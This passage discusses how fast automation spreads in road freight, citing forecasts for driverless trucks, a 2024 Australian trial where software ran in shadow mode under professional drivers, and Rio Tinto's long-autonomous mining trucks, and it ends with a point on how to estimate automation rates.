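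Road freight shows that the pace of automation can depend heavily on the industry, even when the machines are similar. Bratanova and colleagues cite forecasts for driverless road trucks that range from years to decades. In a 2024 Australian trial, the organisers planned to let two trucks drive themselves at night with trained supervisors present. After objections and other feedback, they kept professional drivers in control and ran the software in "shadow mode", where it worked out how to drive but didn't control the truck. Rio Tinto's trucks had by then been driving themselves for more than fifteen years. Estimating a general rate of automation would require evidence from many industries, chosen without regard to how fast they automated and including some where automation failed.
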